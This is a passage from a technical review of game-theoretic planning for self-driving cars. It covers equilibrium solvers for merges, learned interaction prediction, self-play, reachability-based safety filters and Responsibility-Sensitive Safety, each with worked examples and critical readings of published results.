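4. Repeat the whole sweep until no plan changes by more than a small tolerance.

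Each update is an ordinary planning problem for a single vehicle. If the plans stop changing, they form a Nash equilibrium, because no vehicle can improve its plan given the others' plans. *Autonomous Racing with AutoRally Vehicles and Differential Games* (2017) notes that the plans may instead cycle forever.

The merge game can settle or cycle, depending on the order in which the players update. Suppose the ego vehicle is merging and the human is keeping speed, so that they would crash. If the ego vehicle updates first, it switches to waiting, the human has no reason to change, and the process stops at wait/keep. If the human updates first, it stops at merge/yield. If both update at once, the ego vehicle switches to waiting and the human to yielding. Each then responds to the other's holding back by going, and they are back at the crash. *Synergistic Traffic Assignment* (2025) describes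 a similar cycle in route choice, where travellers who want to share a road keep swapping roads and missing each other.

Taking turns prevents that cycle but not every cycle. For example, if a racing car wants to be in a different lane from the car ahead, and the car ahead wants to block it, each car has a reason to switch lanes after the other moves. No pair of definite lane choices is an equilibrium, so taking turns never converges.

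Convergence is much easier to prove in a *potential game*. In such a game, a single function Φ of everyone's plans tracks every player's incentives. Whenever one player changes plan, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff:

u_i(s_i′, s₋ᵢ) − u_i(s_i, s₋ᵢ) = Φ(s_i′, s₋ᵢ) − Φ(s_i, s₋ᵢ).

The merge game has such a function, Φ, which equals 0 for wait/yield, 3 for merge/yield and for wait/keep, and −8 for merge/keep. For example, if the human keeps speed, switching from waiting to merging lowers both the ego vehicle's payoff and Φ by 11. When the players take turns improving their own payoffs, each improvement raises Φ, so they can't return to an earlier pair of choices. Because there are finitely many pairs, they must eventually stop. With continuous steering and speed, the improvements can keep shrinking without reaching zero. *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous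 Driving* (2022) therefore proves convergence to an approximate equilibrium, in which no vehicle could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its plan.

### Games with shared constraints

The merge table treats a crash as a bad payoff. Many planners forbid it instead, which means that the plans open to one vehicle depend on what the others have chosen. A *generalized Nash equilibrium* is a set of plans in which no player can lower its own cost by switching to another plan that the shared constraints still allow:

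J_i(s_i\*, s₋ᵢ\*) ≤ J_i(s_i, s₋ᵢ\*) for every s_i in S_i(s₋ᵢ\*).

Here J_i is player i's cost, and S_i(s₋ᵢ\*) is the set of plans that player i can still carry out given the other players' plans. Forbidding crashes avoids the problem of setting the crash penalty too low, but it assumes that the human observes the constraint as strictly as the ego vehicle does. Once the ego vehicle's plan occupies a gap, the modelled human can only choose plans that make room.

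*Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Käfer, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) combines iterative best response with *graphs of convex sets*, a method for choosing a manoeuvre and a trajectory together. To update one vehicle's plan, the planner holds the other vehicles' paths fixed. For each lane and time step, it removes the road within a safety distance of any other vehicle, leaving a set of gaps. Each gap becomes a node in a graph, with a range of allowed positions and speeds. Edges link gaps that the vehicle could occupy at successive time steps, in the same lane or an adjacent one. A route through the graph determines when to change lane and which gap to enter, and the positions and speeds chosen within the gaps determine the trajectory.

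Finding the optimal route is hard in general, so the planner solves a relaxed version of the problem in which it may choose fractions of several edges. Käfer and colleagues found in simulations that the relaxed solutions gave optimal routes, but they have no proof that this always happens.

Each vehicle's cost depends only on its own speed, lane, acceleration and lane changes, so the total cost of all the vehicles can serve as the potential. An exact update never raises this total. Käfer and colleagues also offer a proof that if each inexact update is within ε of the best possible, no vehicle ends up able to reduce its cost by more than ε. But an inexact update can raise the total cost, which the proof does not account for. A planner would at least have to keep the old plan whenever the new one is worse.

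In the paper's main example, two of six vehicles merge from a lane that ends. The method converged in two sweeps but took 297 seconds on a laptop to plan about nine seconds of driving. The method rebuilds every graph from scratch, so the paper suggests reusing parts of each graph between sweeps. In 100 random cases with four vehicles, the total cost fell at every sweep, as the theory predicts. The algorithm planned for every vehicle in these tests, so the results don't show how people would respond.

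*A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Naidja, Rahal and colleagues, 2026) solves a much smaller game with two players. Each player's cost combines jerk, travel time and the overlap between the cars' safety zones. The solver scores a pair of plans by adding up how much each player could gain by switching alone, so an equilibrium scores zero. It doesn't alternate between the players. In the merge game, merge/keep would score 22, wait/yield would score 6, and the two equilibria would score zero.

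The solver uses *particle swarm optimisation* to find a pair with a score of zero. Many candidate pairs search the space of possible plans, each moving towards both the best pair it has found and the best found by any candidate. The solver compares each pair with only a random sample of alternatives, so a score of zero means that no sampled alternative was better, although an untested one might be. The average solving time ranged from about 20 milliseconds with 50 plans per player to 49 milliseconds with 160.

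Naidja and colleagues also ran the planner on an automated Renault Zoé at a test-track junction without signals. The Zoé and a human-driven car approached from opposite directions and both turned left. In one scenario the human went first while the Zoé slowed to about 2 m/s, and in the other the Zoé went first. Each time, one car had left the conflict area before the other reached it. These runs show that the solver can control a real car, but they included no harder conflicts and no comparison with a predict-then-plan system, so they don't establish that the game made it drive better. Naidja and colleagues expect larger games to be harder to solve because each extra player enlarges the search space and adds constraints.

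*Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations* (2026) limits the number of solver iterations to save time. The resulting plans may not be exact best responses, so the car may act on plans that are not yet an equilibrium.

### Which equilibrium the solver finds

Solving a game faster does not determine which equilibrium to play. The score used by Naidja and colleagues cannot be used to choose between equilibria, because it is zero at all of them.

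In practice, a technical detail of the solver often determines which equilibrium the planner finds. Käfer and colleagues note that their result can depend on the starting plans and the order of updates, as it does in the merge game. In *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024), the solver's initial guess can determine whether a car overtakes on the left or the right. Starting each calculation from the previous solution stops the car from switching back and forth, but the human may still choose a different equilibrium.

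Which equilibrium a solver reaches matters less in a traffic simulator, where one program controls every car. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) accepts whichever local equilibrium its solver reaches, since any of them resolves the conflict. On a road, the cars need to choose the same equilibrium. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) tested robots that followed trajectories from different equilibria. The robots collided in most cases when they followed fixed plans, and in almost all scenarios even in closed loop.

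The planner in Zhang, Han and Grammatico's *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding* (2023) treats the surrounding traffic as one player that either asserts itself or yields. It simulates each combination of the ego vehicle's gap choice and the traffic's response, and calculates the costs. It then picks the Nash equilibrium with the lowest total cost or, if there is none, the Stackelberg solution with the ego vehicle as follower. The planner adjusts the costs using an estimate of how likely the traffic is to yield, which it updates from the traffic's motion.

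They compared this planner with one that always made the ego vehicle the leader, and with EPSILON, which simulates possible manoeuvres and picks the cheapest without solving a game. The test was a merge in the CARLA driving simulator, with 200 runs at each traffic speed:

| Planner | Collisions at about 5 m/s | Collisions at about 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash, lowest total cost** | 1% | 5% |
| **Stackelberg, ego leads** | 6% | 11% |
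| **EPSILON** | 2% | 30% |

At the higher speed, assuming leadership roughly doubled the collision rate. But one crash in twenty merges is still far too many, even though the simulated drivers in the target lane were deliberately made selfish.

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) proposes a way for two vehicles to settle on one equilibrium, but it assumes that each vehicle knows the other's destination. Contingency games postpone the choice by planning a branch for each intention the other driver might have.

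### Adding a game to learned predictions

The solvers above derive other drivers' plans from payoffs that an engineer wrote down. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic can supply these plans instead. GameFormer, a 2023 network, builds level-k reasoning into the predictor. Its level-0 decoder forecasts each road user's path from the map and recent motion. The level-1 decoder revises each path using the level-0 forecasts for everyone else, and further levels repeat the process. The levels are stages of a learned calculation, so they don't measure how deeply real drivers reason.

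Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, keep the predictor and the game separate. Their planner, Bayesian Iterative Best Response (BIBeR), begins with 128 possible four-second paths for the ego vehicle, which come from a rule-based planner named SPDM. A neural network called LAformer supplies five possible paths for each surrounding vehicle, with a probability for each. BIBeR never alters these paths. It only changes how much weight each one gets:

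new weight = old weight × exp(c × R).

R is the path's payoff given the current weights on the other vehicles' paths, and c is a confidence between 0 and 1. In each of ten rounds, the ego vehicle updates first, then the others update in turn.

For example, suppose LAformer predicts an 80% chance that the driver behind a gap holds speed and a 20% chance that the driver brakes. The ego vehicle plans to merge, which gives the driver a payoff of −1.5 for holding speed and 0 for braking. If these payoffs stay fixed and c is 1, the predicted chance that the driver holds speed falls to 47% after one round and 17% after two. The planner now scores merging as much safer, although the driver hasn't done anything yet. With c at 0.2, the chance falls only to 75% after one round.

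The planner calculates the confidence, c, by comparing each vehicle's actual motion with two forecasts, LAformer's original and the version adjusted by the game. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the adjusted forecast is the better one. If a driver keeps going when the game predicted braking, c falls and the planner moves back towards predict-then-plan. The planner has to observe some behaviour before it can make this correction, so the correction offers little protection at the start of an encounter.

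The payoffs also favour the ego vehicle. Its paths earn points for progress and comfort, but other vehicles' payoffs count only collisions and closeness. The other drivers' desire to make progress is reflected only in LAformer's starting probabilities, which repeated rounds can outweigh. The update order also favours the ego vehicle, because it chooses first and the others adapt. When the ego vehicle updated last, BIBeR behaved more like a predict-then-plan system and its scores dropped sharply.

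Distelzweig and colleagues tested BIBeR on nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded driving, and on interPlan, a set of harder scenarios that includes 30 lane changes. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The table gives results with SMART, a learned model of traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle:

| Planner | Val14 (mostly routine) | Test14-hard | interPlan lane changes |
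|---|---|---|---|
| **BIBeR** | 87.4 | 75.7 | 70.0 |
| **SPDM** (same source of paths, no interaction) | 88.5 | 75.0 | 63.4 |
| **PDM-Hybrid** (predicts, then plans) | 89.4 | 72.2 | 54.3 |
| **DTPP** (predicts responses to ego plans) | 62.4 | 54.7 | 45.9 |
| **GameFormer** | 78.1 | 62.5 | 38.0 |

The comparison with SPDM is the most informative, because SPDM chooses from the same kind of paths but assumes that other cars keep a constant velocity. Modeling interaction raised the score by 6.6 points in the lane changes, the 11% improvement that Distelzweig and colleagues report. It lowered the score by 1.1 points on Val14 and by 3 on Test14-random, another set of mostly ordinary scenarios.

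In the lane changes, most of the benefit came from larger safety margins. BIBeR kept an acceptable time to collision in 87% of scenarios, compared with 67% for SPDM. It made slightly less progress and scored lower on comfort (73, compared with 93). There were only 30 scenarios, so the difference in safety margins amounts to six of them.

The result also depends on the simulated traffic. When the other cars followed a simple rule for keeping their distance, BIBeR scored below SPDM on Val14, both Test14 sets and the lane changes. A variant that first filtered the ego paths using constant-velocity forecasts beat SPDM on all four, but by less than half a point in the lane changes. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that LAformer can't predict such unrealistic drivers well. That is plausible, but it would mean that the game's benefit depends on how well the predictor matches the traffic.

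They also replaced LAformer with a network that forecasts all vehicles together, and the Val14 score in rule-based traffic fell from 89.8 to 81.9. They think this is because a joint forecast already determines which vehicle goes first, leaving few outcomes for the game to choose between.

Ten rounds took 257 milliseconds, not counting the time to generate paths and predictions, but replanning ten times a second allows only 100 milliseconds. Two rounds gave nearly the same score but still took 189 milliseconds. Fewer rounds won't be enough, because the measured time was 172 milliseconds even with none. Distelzweig and colleagues expect a faster implementation in C or C++ to meet the limit.

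### Inferring what another driver wants

BIBeR can detect that a driver isn't behaving as the game predicts, but not what that driver wants instead. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimate this with *social value orientation*, a measure from psychology of how people weigh their own rewards against someone else's. An angle φ sets the weights:

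utility = cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × other driver's payoff.

A driver at 0° is egoistic and considers only their own payoff. A driver at 45° is prosocial and weighs both drivers' payoffs equally, and a driver at 90° is altruistic and considers only the other driver's payoff. A driver at −45° is competitive and gains from the other driver's losses.

In the merge game, a human who moves first can keep speed, which gives them a payoff of 3 and the ego vehicle 1, or yield, which reverses the payoffs. Keeping speed has the higher utility for the human if their social value orientation angle is below 45°, and yielding does if it is above 45°. But even an egoist yields if the ego vehicle is certain to merge, and even an altruist keeps speed if it is certain to wait, so both outcomes are equilibria at any angle from 0° to 90°. The planner can infer from the angle which equilibrium the human would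 prefer.

The planner can't observe the angle directly, so it tests many candidates. For each one, it predicts how the driver would move and compares the prediction with the driver's recent motion. The closest match gives the most likely angle. The planner then uses this estimate to solve for a Nash equilibrium. Because iterative best response may need too many rounds, Schwarting and colleagues replace each driver's optimisation with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, as Burger and colleagues do for the follower, and solve for all the drivers at once.

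The predictions were tested on 92 recorded merges on a US highway. Compared with a baseline that treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes, a game between egoistic drivers reduced the mean squared position error by about 5%. Adding social preferences, represented by an angle, reduced the error by 18% with the best fixed angle for each encounter and by 25% with an angle updated during the encounter. Most of the improvement therefore came from the social preferences.

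*Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review, objects that game-theoretic methods of this kind assume access to other drivers' cost functions. Schwarting and colleagues partly answer this by learning the payoffs from recorded driving, so only the angle has to be estimated on the road. However, errors in the rest of the model may distort that estimate. In one recorded merge, the estimate for the driver behind went from egoistic to prosocial and back within seconds, as the driver opened a gap and then closed it. It seems to describe the current manoeuvre more than a stable trait. A driver who brakes for an unrelated reason could look prosocial, and the planner might then expect further cooperation.

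The estimate can also converge late. In a simulated merge, it stayed uncertain until the ego vehicle neared the end of its lane and the two cars began to affect each other. It then converged quickly, but the ego vehicle had less road left to use it.

### Learning to interact through self-play

*Self-play* moves most of the computation into training. Copies of one driving policy share a simulated road and learn by trial and error, each coping with others that are also improving. The policy is a neural network that maps what a car observes to its next action. Once trained, it can choose an action on the road without solving a game. Gigaflow, an influential self-play system, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road.

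Self-play still has to settle on one of several possible equilibria during training. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy on a map of Tartu in Estonia. They set up 63 conflicts between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road yielded in 59% of cases. Hiding the line from the policy changed who yielded in only one case. The copies of the policy had learned a convention that worked among themselves but had little to do with priority on real roads.

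They also found that the policy relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. During training, each car's penalty for collisions was set at random, so some had much less incentive to avoid them than others. Cars with a penalty below a tenth of the maximum were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include such a car. The other car's penalty made little difference, which suggests that a careful driver has limited ability to avoid a collision with a careless one.

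Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use 30 minutes of recorded human driving to steer self-play towards human conventions. They first train a small policy to imitate the recordings. Self-play then rewards reaching the destination and penalises collisions, leaving the road, and choosing actions with probabilities very different from the imitation policy's. Training covers about 63 years of simulated driving but takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

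With the human data, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7% of test scenarios, but departures from the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. A model trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of driving had at-fault collisions in 1.6% of scenarios. The collision figures come from *log replay*, in which other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. They show that the policy fits in better with what people did, but they don't measure how people would respond to it.

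A car may not need self-play, which is training against copies of itself, to score well. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single learning car among recorded and rule-based traffic. Self-play gave no consistent advantage across six closed-loop evaluations, in which the car's actions changed the situations it faced next. Self-play may add little to driving skill, or those evaluations may contain too few encounters in which both drivers have to adjust.

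## Guarantees against the worst another driver could do

Every planner described so far depends on a prediction of what the human will do, and its plan can lead to a crash if the driver does something else. Other researchers have avoided such predictions by proving that no collision occurs if the vehicles move as the equations describe, the sensors report positions and speeds accurately, and nobody brakes, accelerates or steers beyond stated limits. The proof covers a driver who is looking at a phone as well as an aggressive one, because it makes no assumption about why people act as they do. The guarantee no longer holds if a driver exceeds the limits or the ego vehicle's brakes are weaker than the equations describe.

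The limits assumed for the other driver's behavior have to be wide enough that real drivers stay within them, but narrow enough to leave the autonomous car room to drive. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability usually allows for anything the other car can physically do, while Responsibility-Sensitive Safety allows only for what a reasonable driver might do.

### The smallest gap the ego vehicle can secure

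Reachability analysis computes which states a system can reach. The simplest version runs forwards in time and finds everywhere the other car could be. Suppose a car at 20 m/s can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In three seconds it could be anywhere from 25 to 69 metres ahead of where it is now. A planner that stays clear of that whole 44-metre stretch is safe for three seconds, but it gives up far more road than it needs to, because the ego vehicle will see what the other driver does during those seconds and can react.

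Backward reachability takes these reactions into account. It starts from the states in which the cars overlap and finds the earlier states from which the other driver could force an overlap, whatever the ego vehicle did. The calculation models the encounter as a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The ego vehicle tries to maximize the smallest separation during the encounter, and the other driver tries to minimize it.

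Let ℓ(s) be the separation between the cars in state s, with negative numbers for overlap. At the last time step, the value V of a state is simply ℓ(s). At each earlier step k,

V(s, k) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a_A of [ min over a_H of V(s′, k+1) ] },

where a_A is the ego vehicle's action, a_H is the other driver's, and s′ is the state they lead to. Suppose the cars are 2 metres apart. If the ego vehicle brakes, the next state is worth 4 metres if the human keeps to their lane and 1 metre if they swerve in. If it holds its speed, the values are 3 metres and −1 metre. Braking has the better worst case, so the ego vehicle can secure 1 metre. The current separation is larger than that, so the value of the state is 1 metre. If the cars were only half a metre apart now, the value would be half a metre, because the smallest separation has already happened.

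This is almost the same backward calculation as in the strategic layer of Fisac and colleagues' planner, except that it uses the human's worst response instead of averaging over the likely ones. It therefore doesn't require the human's payoffs or a rationality parameter.

With continuous time, the recursion becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

min{ ℓ(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u_A of [ min over u_H of ∇V · f(x, u_A, u_H) ] } = 0.

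The function f gives the rate at which the state x changes under the two drivers' controls, so ∇V · f is the rate at which the cars' motion changes the value. At every state, one of the two terms inside the outer brackets is zero, which means that either the cars are now as close as they will get, or the value stays constant while both drivers use their best controls.

States with negative values form the unsafe set, which a formula can describe in simple cases. Suppose the ego vehicle is following a human driver and both are travelling at 20 m/s. The ego vehicle can brake at 4 m/s² and the human at 8 m/s². The human can stop in 25 metres and the ego vehicle in 50, so the value is the current gap minus 25 metres. Any gap shorter than 25 metres is unsafe, even if the human has no intention of braking.

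### Filtering the planner's actions

A *safety filter* overrides the planner when the planner's action would take the car out of the set of states known to be safe. A computer solves the game in advance and stores the values in a table. On the road, the filter looks up the value and its slope at the current state, which takes almost no time. The filter works with any planner, including the game-theoretic planners from earlier sections, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the plan.

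The crudest filter waits until the value is close to zero and then takes over with the strongest possible evasive action. A gentler one restricts the controls only as far as necessary. When the value falls below a small buffer ε, it permits only controls that satisfy

min over u_H of ∇V · f(x, u_A, u_H) ≥ 0.

The permitted controls are those under which the value can't fall further, whatever the other driver does. The controller picks the one that best follows the original plan.

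Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, tested the gentler design on a full-size car. Two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a short distance, as happens when one car joins a highway and another leaves it. The planner updated its path about three times a second, and the filtered controller ran a hundred times a second. The other car, which a person steered with a joystick, existed only in software, so the ego vehicle always knew the other car's exact position. Average speeds were about 8 m/s (29 km/h), scaled down from 28 m/s.

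The ego vehicle avoided a collision even when the other driver swerved blindly towards it. A controller without the filter didn't react to the swerve, and the crude filter sent the car far outside its lane. The gentler filter made the car swerve less and was nearly as safe as the crude one by Leung and colleagues' measure, which adds up how far and for how long the value was negative.

But the value did become negative, in every run on the car and in every simulation. In theory this can't happen to a car that starts in a safe state and obeys the filter. Leung and colleagues attribute it mainly to the steering. Turning the wheels from one extreme to the other takes about two seconds, but they computed their table as if the car could do it instantly. In one run, the value fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. The cars avoided a collision because the other driver didn't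 then make the worst possible moves, which at −0.3 would have made the cars overlap by 30 centimetres.

A larger buffer would have given the steering time to catch up. But two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes at 8 m/s have a value of only about 0.5, so a buffer above that would have made the filter block the lane swap even with a careful driver in the other car.

At first, the filter also did not account for the edge of the road, and in some runs the car left its lane entirely to get away from the other vehicle. Leung and colleagues added a virtual wall. When they treated the wall as a second reachability problem, the car reacted at the last possible moment and braked almost to a stop. Because a wall doesn't move, the controller could instead account for it along the whole planned path without considering a worst case, and the car then steered back smoothly.

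### The cost of more detail

The obvious fix is to add the steering angle to the state, but each added dimension multiplies the size of the table, as it does for the strategic layer's grid. Leung and colleagues' table has seven dimensions: the other car's relative position (two numbers) and heading, three speeds, and the ego vehicle's rate of turn. Even on a coarse grid, with points 2.5 metres apart along the road, the table has about 10 million points and took 70 hours to compute. An eighth dimension with nine values would bring it to about 90 million points, which would take roughly 26 days if the computing time grew in proportion. Adding a third car to the original seven dimensions would bring it to about 137 billion points.

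Most filters therefore consider the ego vehicle and one other car at a time. They look up one value for each nearby car and require a control that is safe with respect to all of them. This keeps the table small but weakens the guarantee. The ego vehicle may be able to avoid either of two cars alone but not both, because swerving away from one takes it into the other.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DualShield*, use pairwise values twice. Their planner is a diffusion model, which starts from random sequences of controls and refines them step by step into a plan. The value function penalises candidate plans that enter the unsafe set, so the planner tends to avoid situations in which the filter would have to intervene. The filter then checks the chosen control. It allows the value to fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero:

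dV/dt ≥ −α(V),

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. With α(V) = 2V, for example, the value could fall by 2 metres per second when it was 1 metre, by 0.2 when it was 0.1, and not at all when it was zero.

The value function has five dimensions and took about three hours to compute. Yang and colleagues tested the system on U-turns across oncoming traffic, in a simulated intersection at quarter scale. Each of the two oncoming drivers yielded, ignored the ego vehicle or accelerated as hard as possible to get through first. The planner itself always predicted that they would hold their speed. These are the results of 100 runs:

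| Planner | Completed the turn | Collided | Average time to complete | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DualShield** | 100% | 0% | 4.7 s | 0.78 s |
| **DualGuard-MPPI** (same value function, random variations on a plan) | 80% | 0% | 7.4 s | 0.24 s |
| **MBD** (diffusion, penalty for closeness only) | 90% | 10% | 4.3 s | 0.41 s |
| **NMPC** (conventional optimisation) | 0% | 0% | n/a | 0.38 s |

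The comparison with MBD is the most informative about the value function, because both systems use diffusion. Collisions fell from 10% to zero, while turns took 0.4 seconds longer. NMPC also had no collisions, but only because it got stuck and never made the turn.

Zero collisions in 100 independent runs would still be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The guarantee is also weaker than it appears from the equations. The filter may relax its constraint, at a heavy penalty, when no control satisfies it. The table covers collisions only within the next second, but a car at 2 m/s that brakes at the permitted 1 m/s² needs two seconds to stop, so a crash may already be unavoidable from a state with a positive value. The simulated drivers also stayed within the limits assumed in the table, including a tight steering limit of 10 degrees per second, compared with 60 for the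 ego vehicle. The system is still too slow for a real car, since each planning step takes 0.78 seconds and the controls change every 0.1 seconds. Yang and colleagues expect to reduce the planning time by running more of the calculation in parallel.

Neural networks can add dimensions without a grid. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained one to approximate the value function of an eight-dimensional vehicle model. The model's controls are the rates at which steering and drive force change, so it includes the delay that Leung and colleagues' table left out. In tests on a full-size car, a professional driver tried to leave a marked corridor, and the safety filter prevented it in every session, at accelerations up to about 1 g. The corridor was the only hazard, so these tests provide no evidence of how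 the filter handles other drivers.

A network's output is an approximation, so Sahin and colleagues call theirs an "uncertified certificate". They also tested in simulation how the filter performs when it assumes the wrong friction between tyres and road. It kept the car in the corridor when the assumed friction coefficient was within about 0.10 of the true value of 0.92. With an error of 0.20 in either direction, the car left the corridor in about 40% of runs. On a more slippery surface, with a true value of 0.72, the car left the corridor in 73% of runs when the filter overestimated friction by 0.20, and in 17% when it underestimated friction by the same amount. Assuming low friction is therefore safer on slippery roads, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will stay in the corridor.

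### When every other driver is an opponent

Treating the human driver as an opponent can rule out manoeuvres that people perform every day, since most drivers are also trying to avoid a collision. To merge, the ego vehicle has to spend a second or two beside the human's car or just in front of it. From some of those positions, it couldn't escape if the human swerved or accelerated into it. A strict filter keeps the ego vehicle out of those positions, so it may wait at the end of the ramp, as a planner that picks the least bad worst case does in the merge game. Even with the small buffer that Leung and colleagues used, a human who stayed in their own lane but drove slightly towards one side of it could make the ego vehicle swerve.

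*Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (Noronha and Oh, 2026) describes the same problem when a car passes a cyclist, and warns that strict avoidance can stop the car from reaching its destination. In its test set of 60 recorded encounters, human drivers were in states rated unsafe 39% of the time, but none of them hit the cyclist. The rating correctly reflects the worst a cyclist could do, but it is a poor predictor of cyclists' actual behavior.

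Some positions on ordinary roads leave a car with no safe action. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) give the example of a car on a multi-lane highway with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. If the others close in, it cannot avoid a crash. They write that a car could avoid that position altogether only by staying parked.

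The two ways to narrow the worst case are to use a driver model to exclude actions that a person is unlikely to take, and to set a rule for what road users may expect of one another.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took the second way. They worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and named their model *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). It puts numbers on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It has five rules:

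1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the car ahead.
2. Don't move in front of other drivers dangerously.
3. Don't insist on having right of way if others fail to yield.
4. Take extra care where road users may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent a crash whenever this is possible without causing a different one.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as b_f. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b_r or harder. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the safe distance is

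d_min = max{ 0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f) }.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while responding. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding and reaches 21 m/s, then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. In the earlier reachability example, which had the same speeds and braking limits, the boundary of the unsafe set was 25 metres. The response time, including the acceleration during it, adds the other 15.4 metres.

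Changing one assumption at a time gives very different distances:

| Assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| **As above** | 40.4 m |
| **Rear car brakes at 6 m/s²** | 22.0 m |
| **Front car brakes at 10 m/s²** | 45.4 m |
| **Front car stops instantly** | 65.4 m |
| **Response takes 1 second** | 56.5 m |

The guarantee therefore depends on the assumed limits. Suppose an engineer assumes that the ego vehicle can brake at 6 m/s² and has it follow at 22 metres, but worn tyres reduce its braking to 4 m/s². If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle hits it at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). The ego vehicle followed the formula and the proof is correct, but one of the proof's conditions was false. The front car's limit is harder to check, because the car behind can't measure the front car's brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and want regulators to set the limits.

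The proof that a car following the rule never hits the car ahead works by induction. As long as the distance is safe, there is no collision. When it first becomes unsafe, the rear car must make the RSS *proper response*, which is to accelerate by no more than a during the response time and then brake by at least b_r until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula guarantees enough room for this. Once the distance is safe again, the argument starts over. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked version of this proof for motion along the lane, and a method for turning the model into code that the proof still covers. The computer check rules out mistakes in the mathematics but not in the choice of limits.

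RSS needs no table of states because it fixes the evasive action in advance, whereas reachability analysis searches for the best one. It also considers the ego vehicle and one other car at a time. Each car ahead sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies all of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules so that these limits can't contradict one another. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, that car could have to accelerate and brake at once.

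The response time includes the computer's delay as well as the brakes'. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) applies the formula to cars that send part of their planning to a remote server over a wireless link. It adds a "guarded" state, in which the gap is too short for the slower remote response but long enough to switch back to the car's own computer. In the example above, suppose the car responds in 0.5 seconds by itself and in 1 second with the server, and needs 0.1 seconds to switch. Any gap between about 43.5 and 56.5 metres is then guarded, and the car should prepare to switch.

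RSS forbids fewer merges than strict reachability, but it can still require larger gaps than traffic leaves. It treats a situation as dangerous when the cars are too close both along the road and across it, so the ego vehicle needs a safe distance to the driver behind before it moves into the lane. If that driver takes 1 second to respond and the other limits stay the same, the distance is 56.5 metres. With another 40.4 metres to the car in front, the ego vehicle needs a gap of nearly 100 metres plus its own length. Cars travelling at 20 m/s with two-second gaps leave 40 metres. To merge in such traffic, the ego vehicle would have to assume quicker responses or gentler braking, and the guarantee would cover only drivers who matched those assumptions.

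### Never causing a collision, and never being in one

Mobileye's white paper *Implementing the RSS Model* states that a car that follows RSS "will never cause an accident". Such a car can still be in an accident, for example if another driver hits it from behind while it is stopped at a red light. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that no car sharing the road with humans can promise to avoid every collision. They show that there would be no collisions if every road user kept to the rules and the assumed limits, but human drivers regularly follow too closely and react too late.

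Because the guarantee only covers who is responsible for a collision, a safety engineer can't use it in place of a count of collisions. Drivers who follow too closely will sometimes run into an automated car that brakes hard whenever the distance ahead becomes slightly too short. Under RSS, the driver behind is responsible for each of those collisions, so the car could keep its guarantee while being in more crashes than the human drivers it replaced. The fifth rule, which requires a car to avoid a crash if it can, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because once the driver behind is too close, the car may have no way to avoid the crash.

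### Who is responsible

RSS holds a road user responsible for a collision if they failed to make the proper response. The introduction *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) points out that this part of the model isn't strictly a theorem. RSS derives the absence of collisions from defined conditions, but it states its principles of responsibility in ordinary language, so the argument that a car satisfies them is informal. The same work describes such arguments as valuable for explaining a car's behaviour to the public and settling liability.

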